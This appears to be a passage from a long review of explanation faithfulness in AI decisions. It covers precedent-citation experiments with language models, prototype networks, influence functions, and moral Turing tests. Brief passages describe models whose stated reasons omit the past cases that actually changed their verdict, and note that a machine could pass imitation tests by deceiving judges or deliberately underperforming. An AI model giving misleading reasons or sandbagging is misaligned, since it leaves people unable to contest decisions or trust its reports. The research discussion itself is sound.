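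The past cases did not reliably improve decisions. Without them, Sol agreed with the human judgement 94.9 per cent of the time. When the keyword search supplied past cases with their correct labels, Sol's agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points and Opus's by 19.7. These figures cover only 39 requests, and for most of the sample the policy did not directly settle the answer, so the human judgement is open to dispute. Still, when a system displays past decisions as support, retrieving them may have made its decision worse.

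### Cited without mattering, and mattering without a citation

The two experiments point to opposite failures. A model can name an authority that makes no difference to its verdict. The best evidence for this comes from the human rights and Supreme Court cases in which the model's answer should have changed but often did not. That evidence concerns treaty articles and areas of law, though, and the CaseHOLD results leave open whether the same is true of precedents.

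A precedent can also determine the verdict while the stated reason mentions only the written rule. When the labels on the three weaker claims changed from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek went from no approvals to six. In an example from Yao and colleagues, it justified one of those approvals by citing the policy's third criterion and stating that the hot water "is a special amenity that does not function". After seeing the stronger claims, it called the same hot water a "minor inconvenience". Both reasons come from the same criterion, and neither mentions the past cases that changed the decision.

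Here the precedents determined the decision and the model gave a rule to explain it, which is the reverse of what skeptics usually suspect. A guest who received this explanation would argue about what counts as an amenity, without knowing that the outcome depended on three old decisions, one of which might be wrong.

It is unknown how often this happens, because Yao and colleagues print a few sample reasons but do not count how many mention the past cases. The prompt also asked for only one sentence and told the model to apply the written criteria, so one would expect the reason to refer to a criterion. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation which omits an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer, many of the explanations that left out the hint passed other tests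 of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. This objection is persuasive when the model has only one sentence, but it is weaker for someone who wants to contest the decision, because they would need to challenge the part that was left out.

### What a combined test would measure

A single experiment could look for both failures by changing the past cases and reading the reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues provide a template in their work on loans and hiring. For the pairs of applications in which the decision changed, they counted how often the reasoning gave the altered attribute as a reason. Mentioning it in passing was not enough. If the share was 30 per cent or less, they classed the influence as unstated. For precedents, one would change the label of a past case and calculate two rates:

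unstated influence = (decisions that changed without citing the past case) ÷ (all decisions that changed)

idle citation = (decisions that cited the past case but did not change) ÷ (all decisions that cited it)

The second rate is an upper limit on the share of citations that made no difference, because a decision can stay the same when another precedent supports it equally well, as R did for System A.

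Chance affects both rates, because a model that approves a request half the time will give different verdicts in half of all pairs of identical runs. Arcuschin and colleagues deal with this by comparing the number of changes in each direction, which should be about equal if only chance is causing them. Another solution is to repeat each decision many times, as Yao and colleagues did with DeepSeek.

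Each experiment's prompt also made the failure it found more likely. Sadhu and colleagues required the models to name an authority, and nearly all the answers did. Yao and colleagues pointed the model to the written criteria, and the reasons printed in the paper refer to those criteria. A fair test would ask the model what its decision depended on, allow several sentences, and let it mention a rule, a past case or both.

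Yao and colleagues changed three labels together, so their result shows that the set of cases mattered but not which case did. A model that cites one precedent makes a more specific claim, and testing that claim would also require relabelling only the cited case.

According to Sadhu and colleagues, Jambula's FACET (2026) altered the facts of US tort cases and checked whether models revised their account of which factors mattered. The models did so for moderately canonical factors but not for highly canonical ones, presumably those that legal texts discuss most. A model might, for example, list foreseeability in every negligence case because such lists usually contain it. Its explanation would then seem sound to a lawyer even when the facts no longer supported it.

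### Legal factors inside the model

Another approach is to look for the factors in a model's internal activity. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, searched three small open models for all 26 trade-secret factors from CATO, an older program for teaching legal argument. These include deception, bribery and security measures, which appeared in the disputes above. They had a language model write thousands of short passages, most built around one factor. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a passage contained a given factor.

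The probes identified every factor almost perfectly in all three models. Zhang and Ashley also used a method that breaks a model's activity into thousands of components, and found that a single well-chosen component could usually identify a factor with good accuracy. In the smallest model, the same component was the best indicator both that a product could be reverse-engineered and that the defendant actually did so, which lawyers treat as separate factors.

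However, a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages also did almost perfectly, so the probes may have detected typical wording rather than a legal concept. Even if the model does represent deception, that would not show that it uses this representation to decide a dispute or to judge whether a precedent applies.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a component that is active when a small model processes an unfamiliar name. Pushing the component far beyond its normal range made the model decline to answer, which suggests that it controls this behaviour, but setting it to values that occur with ordinary text had very little effect. They propose copying the component's natural value from one of two matched inputs to the other and measuring how much of the difference in behaviour this transfers.

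The same test could be applied to precedents. A researcher could write two versions of a past case, one with deception and one without, and find a new dispute that the model decides differently depending on which version it sees. The researcher would then copy the deception component from one version to the other without changing the text. If the verdict changed to match, the model would be using that factor of the precedent, regardless of its written reasons. Zhang and Ashley changed nothing inside their models and leave such experiments to future work.

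## Whether a neural network's decision can be traced to particular training cases

The experiments on precedents worked because researchers could change the past cases in the prompt. They cannot do the same with training cases, because a trained network decides with its weights alone, and editing a training case afterward does not change those weights.

Researchers have found three ways to identify training cases related to a decision. Twin systems find the training cases that the network handles most like the new one. Prototype networks store pieces of training images and use them to compute scores. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how an output would have differed if one case had been missing from training. These methods measure different things, so they can identify different cases for the same decision.

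### Cases that the network treats alike

A twin system weights each feature by its effect on the network's output before it looks for similar cases, which can change the case it finds. Suppose a network prices houses mainly by size and hardly at all by age, so size gets a weight of 0.9 and age a weight of 0.1. The table compares a new house with two earlier sales, measuring distance as the sum of the squared differences.

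| Earlier sale | Difference in size | Difference in age | Plain distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House A | 1 | 3 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |
| House B | 2 | 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3.6 + 0 = 3.6 |

A plain search finds House B, which is the same age as the new house but differs from it in size more than House A does. Size most affects the network's price. The weighted search finds House A. An estate agent could cite either sale to defend the price, but House A is better evidence of how the network arrived at it.

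This only works if the weights are right, and there are many ways to calculate them. According to Keane and Kenny, a South Korean group, Shin and colleagues, ran the first comparative tests from about 1999. They calculated weights from a network in four ways and used each set to retrieve cases that should match the network's prediction. They used semiconductor manufacturing data first, then standard data sets, including one on breast cancer. Two methods seemed to do best, including the one described earlier, which sets features to zero. The ranking varied between data sets, though, so a method that suits one network may suit another less well.

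All four methods give a feature the same weight for every new case. If a garden raises the price of a family house but not of a city flat, a single average weight will be wrong for both. Park and colleagues, from the same group, calculated separate weights for each new case and got much better results. However, they trained their network to produce the weights rather than the predictions, so Keane and Kenny don't count it as a twin. Keane and Kenny also complain that most papers, even recent ones, overlook the need to compare weighting methods.

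Even with perfect weights, the distance calculation would only measure resemblance. By definition, both halves of a twin use the same data, but the calculation does not require this. It would work just as well on a house sold after the network's training ended. If that house came out nearest, the network would treat the two houses alike, even though it could not have learned from the sale.

### A score computed from stored patches

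Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, wanted comparison with past cases to be part of the decision. They built ProtoPNet, an image classifier, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A standard image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers.
2. ProtoPNet measures the distance *d* from each patch to each of its prototypes, which are lists of numbers of the same kind. There are ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all.
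3. It converts the distances into similarities and keeps the best match for each prototype.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

The two formulas are:

similarity = log((*d*² + 1) ÷ (*d*² + ε))

score for a species = (weight 1 × similarity to prototype 1) + (weight 2 × similarity to prototype 2) + …

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, and training later adjusts these weights. With the starting weights, the first match would add 3.954 to the clay-coloured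 sparrow's score and the second would subtract about 0.72.

During the first stage of training, a prototype can take any values. The training procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. The formula now uses the numbers of a real patch, which ProtoPNet displays as its explanation. Chen and colleagues call the network interpretable for this reason. They write that its explanations, unlike those made after the fact, are "actually used during classification".

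They are right about the last steps of the calculation. Changing a stored prototype in the trained network directly changes the scores, just as changing P's label changed System A's decision. But the score depends much less directly on the photograph the patch came from. If that photograph had been missing from training, the prototype would probably have ended up on a similar patch from another bird of the same species. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, moving a prototype a short distance has only a limited effect on the correct species' score. The displayed patch therefore represents many photographs that shaped the prototype.

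The explanation also leaves out how the network learned to describe patches. Its first layers came from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Those images helped determine every distance in the formula, but none of them can appear as a prototype.

### Classifying birds with pieces of cars

A person who sees two patches side by side with a high similarity score will naturally look for what they have in common, but the network computes similarity as a distance between lists of numbers. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that what the network scores as similar can differ from what a person sees as similar. They found that specially designed noise, or even artifacts from ordinary JPEG compression, could distort ProtoPNet's matching and produce incoherent decisions.

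*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on networks of this kind and found the problem still unsolved. A match does not show whether it is based on shape, colour or texture. The review reproduces an example in which ProtoTree, a related network, gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person.

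Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, made the point more dramatically with ProtoViT, a newer prototype network. They trained it normally on bird photographs, then replaced the bird prototypes with the patches of car photographs whose internal descriptions were closest to them, and fine-tuned the network. For comparison, they also trained networks in which they switched to car photographs only at the step that ties prototypes to real patches. The table shows the percentage of bird photographs that each of three versions of ProtoViT classified correctly.

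| Version | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes from training | Car prototypes substituted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

The best version lost only 1.5 percentage points. For one photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important match was between the bird's eye and a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

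The network had learned from bird photographs to tell birds apart, and accuracy of about 85 per cent required a deliberate search for car parts that it already represented in much the same way as bird parts. A normally trained ProtoViT would show birds. Still, the experiment shows that good accuracy does not guarantee meaningful prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek add that people who look for a resemblance tend to find one, such as between a black wing and a black car door, so a poor match may go unnoticed when the patches are small.

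The headlight explanation is also faithful in that ProtoViT computed the auklet's score from its similarity to a headlight, and a different prototype would have given a different score. A case can therefore be used in the calculation without being a sensible reason for the result.

### One explanation for two kinds of penguin

ProtoPNet causes a separate problem by normally displaying only the prototypes with the highest similarities. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* with an invented network that uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins.

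| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity in photo 1 | Similarity in photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The royal penguin scores 115 in both photos, while the emperor penguin scores 47 in the first and 137 in the second, so the classification changes from royal to emperor. But the strongest match in both photos is the royal beak, with a similarity of 8. If the network displays only its strongest match, it gives the same explanation for two different answers.

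Soria and colleagues propose adding prototypes until the explanation guarantees the classification. They call the result an abductive explanation, which is a set of facts such that every image that fits them gets the same classification. The royal beak alone does not guarantee the classification. The reader can infer from it that no other similarity exceeds 8, but if all three prototypes that favour the emperor penguin reached 8 and the royal crest stayed at 0, the emperor penguin would win by 216 to 120.

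Adding the second-strongest match, the emperor neck patch with a similarity of 3, guarantees the classification. No remaining similarity can exceed 3, so the royal penguin wins 95 to 81 even in the worst case. The explanation is complete only once it includes this weak match to a feature of the other species. Lawyers do something similar when they explain why a precedent for the other side does not apply.

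For real networks, a guarantee takes far more than two prototypes. On the bird photographs, it took 239 on average, with 217 when the network was right and 352 when it was wrong. The average was below ten on only one of seven data sets, a collection of handwritten digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations limited to ten prototypes, the usual number in their comparison, are misleading.

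That conclusion goes somewhat further than the averages support. For car photographs that the network classified correctly, the average was 12.3 prototypes, so many individual explanations could have had ten or fewer. A guarantee is also a demanding standard, because the method has to rule out combinations of similarities that perhaps no real photograph could produce. A shorter list can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since it can still be accurate about the prototypes it contains. But a reader who takes ten prototypes to be the whole reason for the classification will usually be wrong.

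### Repairs to prototype networks

The length of a guaranteed explanation depends heavily on the network's design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) compared five networks on the bird photographs. ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average, while three others needed between 58 and 95. PIP-Net needed only 18, although the number varied widely between photographs. PIP-Net gives most prototypes a weight of zero for most species and allows no negative weights. As a result, far fewer prototypes can affect the outcome.

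This improvement makes it harder to trace a decision to a training case. In PIP-Net, a prototype is one of the numbers in the network's description of a patch, and no step replaces it with a patch from a training photograph. Baniecki and Biecek note that this protects PIP-Net from their substitution of car parts. The training patches a user sees are therefore illustrations found afterwards, as in a twin system, and the score does not depend on them.

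Other repairs try to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to human judgement. Elhadri and colleagues describe networks that show several patches for each prototype, which makes their common feature easier to spot, and one that separates colour from the rest of the match. In other designs, people inspect the prototypes and remove those that show background. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) selects prototypes that look more like the input, and scored about 17 per cent better on average than the best earlier network on automatic measures of visual similarity. Its designers acknowledge that human judgements would have been the ideal test. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) ties prototypes to named concepts that people can check, because prototypes learned without names may capture recurring visual patterns that mean nothing to a person.

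Supporters of prototype networks can accept most of these criticisms. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, read Hoffmann and colleagues as raising awareness of a weakness rather than rejecting the approach. The weakness concerns what a similarity score means, so supporters can still claim that the score is part of the calculation. But the repairs address only what people see in a prototype. To find out what a training photograph taught the network, one has to ask how the network would behave if it had been trained without that photograph.

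### How influence functions work

The leave-one-out test answers that question directly, but it would mean retraining a large network once for every training case. Influence functions replace the retraining with an estimate that needs only the finished network. The idea dates from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. The formula for the influence of a training case *z* on a new case *q* is:

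influence = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(*z*)

- L is the loss, a measure of the network's error on a case.
- ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of that loss. It has one entry for each weight in the network, which gives the rate at which the error on *z* rises as that weight increases. ∇L(*q*) is the same for the new case.
- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the gradients themselves change as the weights change, averaged over the training data. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the missing pull of *z* into an estimate of how far the weights would have moved.
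- The raised T means that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

Dividing by the number of training cases gives an estimate of the leave-one-out influence, which is how much the error on *q* would have risen if *z* had been left out of training.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is its guess at the price of any house, and the loss is half the squared error. After training on 100 houses with an average price of 5 (in units of $100,000), the guess is 5. One of those houses, *z*, sold for 9, and a new house, *q*, is worth 6. The gradients are 5 − 9 = −4 for *z* and 5 − 6 = −1 for *q*, and H is 1. The influence is (−1) × 1 × (−4) = 4, so removing *z* should raise the loss on *q* by about 4 / 100 = 0.040. Retraining without *z* lowers the guess to about 4.96 and raises the loss on *q* from 0.500 to 0.541, an increase of 0.041, which is very close to the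 estimate.

The formula works so well because the model's loss is bowl-shaped and training has reached the bottom. Neural networks rarely meet either condition. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain that the networks' losses often have flat or downward-curving directions, and that developers usually stop training before the loss settles. The standard corrections make the formula usable again, but the result no longer estimates the effect of leave-one-out retraining. It comes closer to measuring how the trained network would respond if a case counted slightly more or less.

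The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a network with a billion parameters, it would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so every practical method uses an approximation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used one to apply the technique to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest models it had been applied to were image networks with 300 million.

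### Comparing the estimates with retraining

To check an estimate of a training case's influence, researchers can remove the case and retrain the network. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) did this with a small network and a standard data set about concrete. The correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero. Chance differences between training runs affected the results much more than removing any one case, but the predictions correlated with the results when the researchers averaged over many runs.

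So the method can predict the effects of single training cases, but only as averages over many networks. Someone who wants to know why a particular network refused a loan learns only what networks trained in the same way tend to do.

Researchers often avoid the noise by removing many cases at once. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a common test that uses 100 networks, each trained on a different half of the data. For each network, researchers add up the influence estimates of the cases in its half to predict its error on a new case. The test measures how well these predictions rank the networks by their actual error. A high score shows that the estimates are good when added together, but the estimate for any single case may still be far off.

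Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used large groups of training sentences to study how language models learn grammar. A model should learn, for example, to prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself". For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they ranked about 2.4 million training sentences by influence and set aside those that contained the pattern. They then deleted the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and retrained the model.

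For all 15 patterns and all five models that Dai and colleagues tested, deleting the sentences selected for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by a median of only 0.3.

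This is strong evidence that influence functions can find groups of training cases that matter, at least in small models of about 67 million parameters. It doesn't show whether they can do the same for a single sentence, because each group made up about 2.5 per cent of the training data. Dai and colleagues decline to interpret the scores as predictions of what retraining would do.

Their results also suggest that the training cases most similar to a new case are not always the most influential. For the five patterns common enough to allow the comparison, deleting 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern did less damage than deleting the influential sentences that lacked it. Many sentences with the pattern remained in the data, which may explain part of the difference. Still, if decisions by precedent work in a similar way, the cases that taught a model how to decide a dispute may not be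 the ones a lawyer would cite.

### Searching for the source of a fact

Results on language models have been mixed from the start. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to errors in the approximation, uncertainty about whether training had converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's weights does not necessarily bring a corresponding change in its behaviour.

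Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2026. They trained a second model after removing all the sentences they could find that contained a grammatical pattern or supported a fact. They kept only the questions that the full model answered correctly and the second model did not, so the removed sentences had presumably made the difference. They then tested whether influence functions, applied to the full model, would identify those sentences. The table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the pattern or supported the fact, for the best of three approximations.

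| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten on target |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, from a mixed collection of texts | up to 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | up to 26% |

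For "himself" and "herself", an ordinary keyword search was correct every time. In the other rows, it never did better than the influence functions and usually did worse. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

Tracing a fact to training sentences comes closest to what a reader expects from a citation, but the results for facts are among the weakest. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the top sentences would ideally mention both Paris and France. With the most consistent of the three approximations, only 19 per cent of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned both halves of a fact, and 66 per cent mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute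 to a step in the calculation that gives very short sentences extra weight.

However, a sentence that mentions only Paris may still have influenced the model, which may have learned partly from how often a name occurs. The researchers had also removed sentences with only one of the two names, unless that name was very common. Some of the sentences they counted as misses were therefore among those whose removal made the model lose the fact. The test measures whether the top sentences look relevant to a person, which can differ from whether they influenced the model.

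Removing the evidence for a fact often made no difference to the answer. Accuracy on the facts the training texts covered fell only from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent in one model and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent in the other. The models could usually reach the same answers some other way, as System A did when it used R in place of P. A landmark judgment that thousands of documents quote would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

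### Building a language model that is easier to trace

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, combine prototypes with influence functions. Their model, PRISM, has up to 1.6 billion parameters and performs about as well on standard tests as ordinary models of the same size. Before it chooses each word or part of a word, it compares its internal state with thousands of prototypes and keeps only the closest. The score of each possible next word is a sum:

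score = (contribution of prototype 1) + (contribution of prototype 2) + … + (remainder)

The remainder covers whatever the prototypes do not capture. Developers can inspect each contribution, and weakening a prototype can suppress an unwanted behaviour without further training. Because few prototypes are active at a time, estimating which training texts affected them also takes much less computation. In one experiment, this method was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a leading approximation of influence functions. Its rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, which Ley and colleagues treat as a strong reference but not as the truth.

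A PRISM prototype, however, is the centre of a cluster of similar contexts rather than a single training case. ProtoPNet ties each prototype to one training patch, but Ley and colleagues decided against this because the same context can continue in many ways. PRISM can therefore calculate exactly how much a cluster contributed to a word, but it can only estimate which training texts were responsible.

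### Three claims about a training case

When a system displays a training case beside its decision, it may be making any of three claims. Each calls for a different test.

| Claim | Method that supports it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The network treats these cases alike | Twin systems | Make the same change to both cases and see whether the network's outputs move together |
| The network computed the score from this case | Prototype networks | Replace the stored patch in the trained network and recompute the score |
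| This case changed what the network learned | Influence functions | Train many networks with and without the case and compare the averages |

Any of these claims can be true when the others are false. A network can treat a new house like one that sold after the network was trained, even though that sale played no part in the calculation or the training. ProtoViT computed the auklet's score from a car headlight, but it had learned to recognise auklets from photographs of birds. The sentences that Dai and colleagues deleted affected what their models learned about a grammatical pattern, although none of those sentences contained it.

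The picture shown with the decision looks the same whichever claim is true, and a phrase such as "because it resembles this case" could express any of them. In GenEth, a person can check by hand whether a case fits the clause that determined an action and whether the clause would exist without that case. In a large network, testing even the third claim for one case may take hundreds of training runs.

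The neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia supports only the first claim. The researchers would have had to retrain it without the cited patient's record to find out whether that record affected what it learned.

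## Whether agreement with human experts shows that the machine had the right reasons

Checking one citation can take hundreds of training runs, so researchers more often compare a system's answers with what people say. Repeated agreement with ethicists can suggest that a machine has similar reasons, and that the past cases it cites are ones an ethicist would also have relied on, but it doesn't prove either. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations of language models focus mainly on whether the models match human judgements. GenEth, the program that turns ethicists' verdicts into a principle for machines, went through an early test of this kind.

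### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested testing a machine's answers instead of arguing over the definition of intelligence. Anderson and Anderson applied the idea to ethics. In their Ethical Turing Test, an ethicist and a machine each choose the better action in the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its choices match the ethicist's. They asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, whether to press a patient who has refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

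The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of their 140 responses, or 88 per cent. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

However, one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth on all 28 questions. The other four agreed with it on 25, 25, 24 and 21 questions, a total of 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent.

The choice of questions matters more, because 17 of the 28 were cases that GenEth had learned from, and its principle fits all of those by design. An outside ethicist who agrees with GenEth on one of them is agreeing with a verdict that people had already supplied. That shows that ethicists agree about the case, but not how well GenEth handles a new one. Six of the eight questions on assisted driving were the six cases in the earlier table of driving cases. The only new ones were a driver slightly over the speed limit and a driver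 who brakes for a bale of hay, with no mention of a vehicle behind.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that MedEthEx, an earlier program from the same line of work, at best approximates what one ethicist would advise. A single medical ethicist trained it by judging what a physician should do in various situations, and it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. If its answers match the trainer's, it has copied the trainer well, but another ethicist may still reject those answers.

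The Ethical Turing Test also recorded only which action each ethicist chose. In Case 5, a driver is going far above the speed limit without excuse. An ethicist who wants the car to take over is probably thinking of the people this driver might kill. In GenEth's record, however, both actions score 0 on harm to people, and the clause that covers the case treats speeding as bad in itself. That reason would still apply on an empty desert road, where the ethicist's would not. The test counts a match because the ethicist and GenEth choose the same action.

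The ethicists also weren't asked whether the relevant clause was right, or whether the case GenEth would cite was a good precedent. As Case 3 showed, the program's graph can link a case to a clause that the case did nothing to shape. Such errors would not change the agreement figure, even if every link in the graph were wrong.

### Tests that reward imitation

The Ethical Turing Test was inspired by the moral Turing test that Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000. Judges read moral discussion by a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. A machine could fail by being noticeably better than the person, so Allen and his colleagues also suggested a comparative version in which the judges say whose answers are more moral.

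Critics object that any test like the Ethical Turing Test rests on imitation. A machine can pass by deceiving its judges, by reasoning poorly but giving acceptable answers, or by behaving worse than it is able to, since resembling a person is enough. They would rather verify the design, which means building a system whose reasoning people can inspect and use to predict reliably what it will do. GenEth does well by that standard, because once someone has supplied the duty values, its five clauses are enough to work out what the car will do. The Ethical Turing Test did not use those clauses.

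Language models made the comparative test practical because they can write moral explanations for people to judge. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 68 undergraduates on a philosophy course to explain why each of ten actions was or was not wrong. The actions included robbing a passer-by at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each action, the researchers chose a high-quality student answer and paired it with GPT-4's first answer.

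The final sample of 286 people compared the answers before learning that a machine had written half of them, and only seven guessed this. GPT-4 passed the comparative test, because participants rated its answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and agreed with them more. The preference was fairly small, with a median for overall quality of −1.4 on a scale from −10 (choosing the machine in all ten pairs) to +10 (choosing the student in all ten). GPT-4 failed the original test, because 80 per cent of participants identified the machine's answer more than half the time once they were told that each pair contained one.

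*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

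Developers have long since replaced both models, so these results now matter mainly for what they show about the raters. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the preference to style. The original data make this plausible. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to be brief. When asked how the two kinds of answer differed, 70 per cent of participants mentioned word choice, and the same share mentioned length.

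Readers' agreement with a justification also depends on who they think wrote it. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, showed 153 people justifications by humans and by models from the GPT-3.5 family. Participants agreed less with a justification if they believed a machine had written it, whether or not one had. In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the models' justifications but tended to think the ones they accepted came from people. A reader's belief about the author cannot change how a model reached its answer, so ratings that shift with this belief are a poor guide to the model's reasons.

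### When agreement figures mislead

Agreement can be hard to establish even without considering reasons. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations compared with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Both findings can hold because a correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall together. If people rate three actions −2, 0 and 2 and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is perfect, although the model disagrees about two of the three. Similarly, the models in the study tended to rate good actions as better than people did and bad actions as worse.

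Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as slight as renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people do not hold up. A model's explanation presumably never mentions the labels, so they are another influence on the decision that the stated reasons omit.

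### Performance and competence

Researchers now often separate moral performance from moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) defines performance as producing morally acceptable outputs, and competence as the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. It takes the distinction from *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026).

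Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to testing for competence. The first is what they call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this as the difficulty of distinguishing a model that works through a moral problem from one that only repeats what it picked up in training. The second obstacle is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of which are not moral. The third is pluralism. People around the world with incompatible moral views use the same model, and its answers can reflect several of these views without consistently following any one of them.

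The facsimile problem affects reasons as much as verdicts. A model trained on thousands of discussions of the trolley problem can reproduce the usual verdict and the usual reasons for it, and an expert who grades both will be satisfied. Comparisons with experts are therefore least informative on well-known dilemmas. The same difficulty arises with famous legal precedents, which a model may have seen in training alongside the usual arguments about them.

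Haas and colleagues argue that a model's reasons matter even to someone who only wants good decisions, because competence is likely to be the best evidence that the model will keep performing well at scale. UAB, one author's university, gives the example of deciding who receives an organ transplant. Nobody can test every combination of patients in advance, so a hospital has to rely on the model's reasons carrying over to patients unlike those in the tests.

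### Grading the reasons

If matching verdicts is not enough, experts or other readers can grade the reasons. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) use an analogy in *Discerning What Matters* to show why this is necessary. Nobody would call a system good at mathematics because it perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions, since it would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger.

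They divided moral competence into five skills:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a situation
- judging how important each feature is
- giving the reason why each feature matters
- combining the reasons into an overall judgement
- recognising what further information is needed

Six language models and a group of ordinary people answered questions on all five skills for 12 short scenarios from published research. Another 590 people read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each skill. All the models did at least as well as the human respondents on every skill.

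Kilov and colleagues suspected that the scenarios had made this too easy. The writer of a typical scenario does much of the work of finding the relevant features by leaving out irrelevant detail, using words such as "steal" or "lie" that show what is at stake, and ending with an explicit dilemma. For a second experiment, they prepared 12 unpublished scenarios without the loaded language and with relevant features scattered among irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

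The results come from a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a strength for each competitor from the outcomes of paired contests. If β is a model's strength relative to the ordinary human respondents, then:

chance that a rater prefers the model's answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β))

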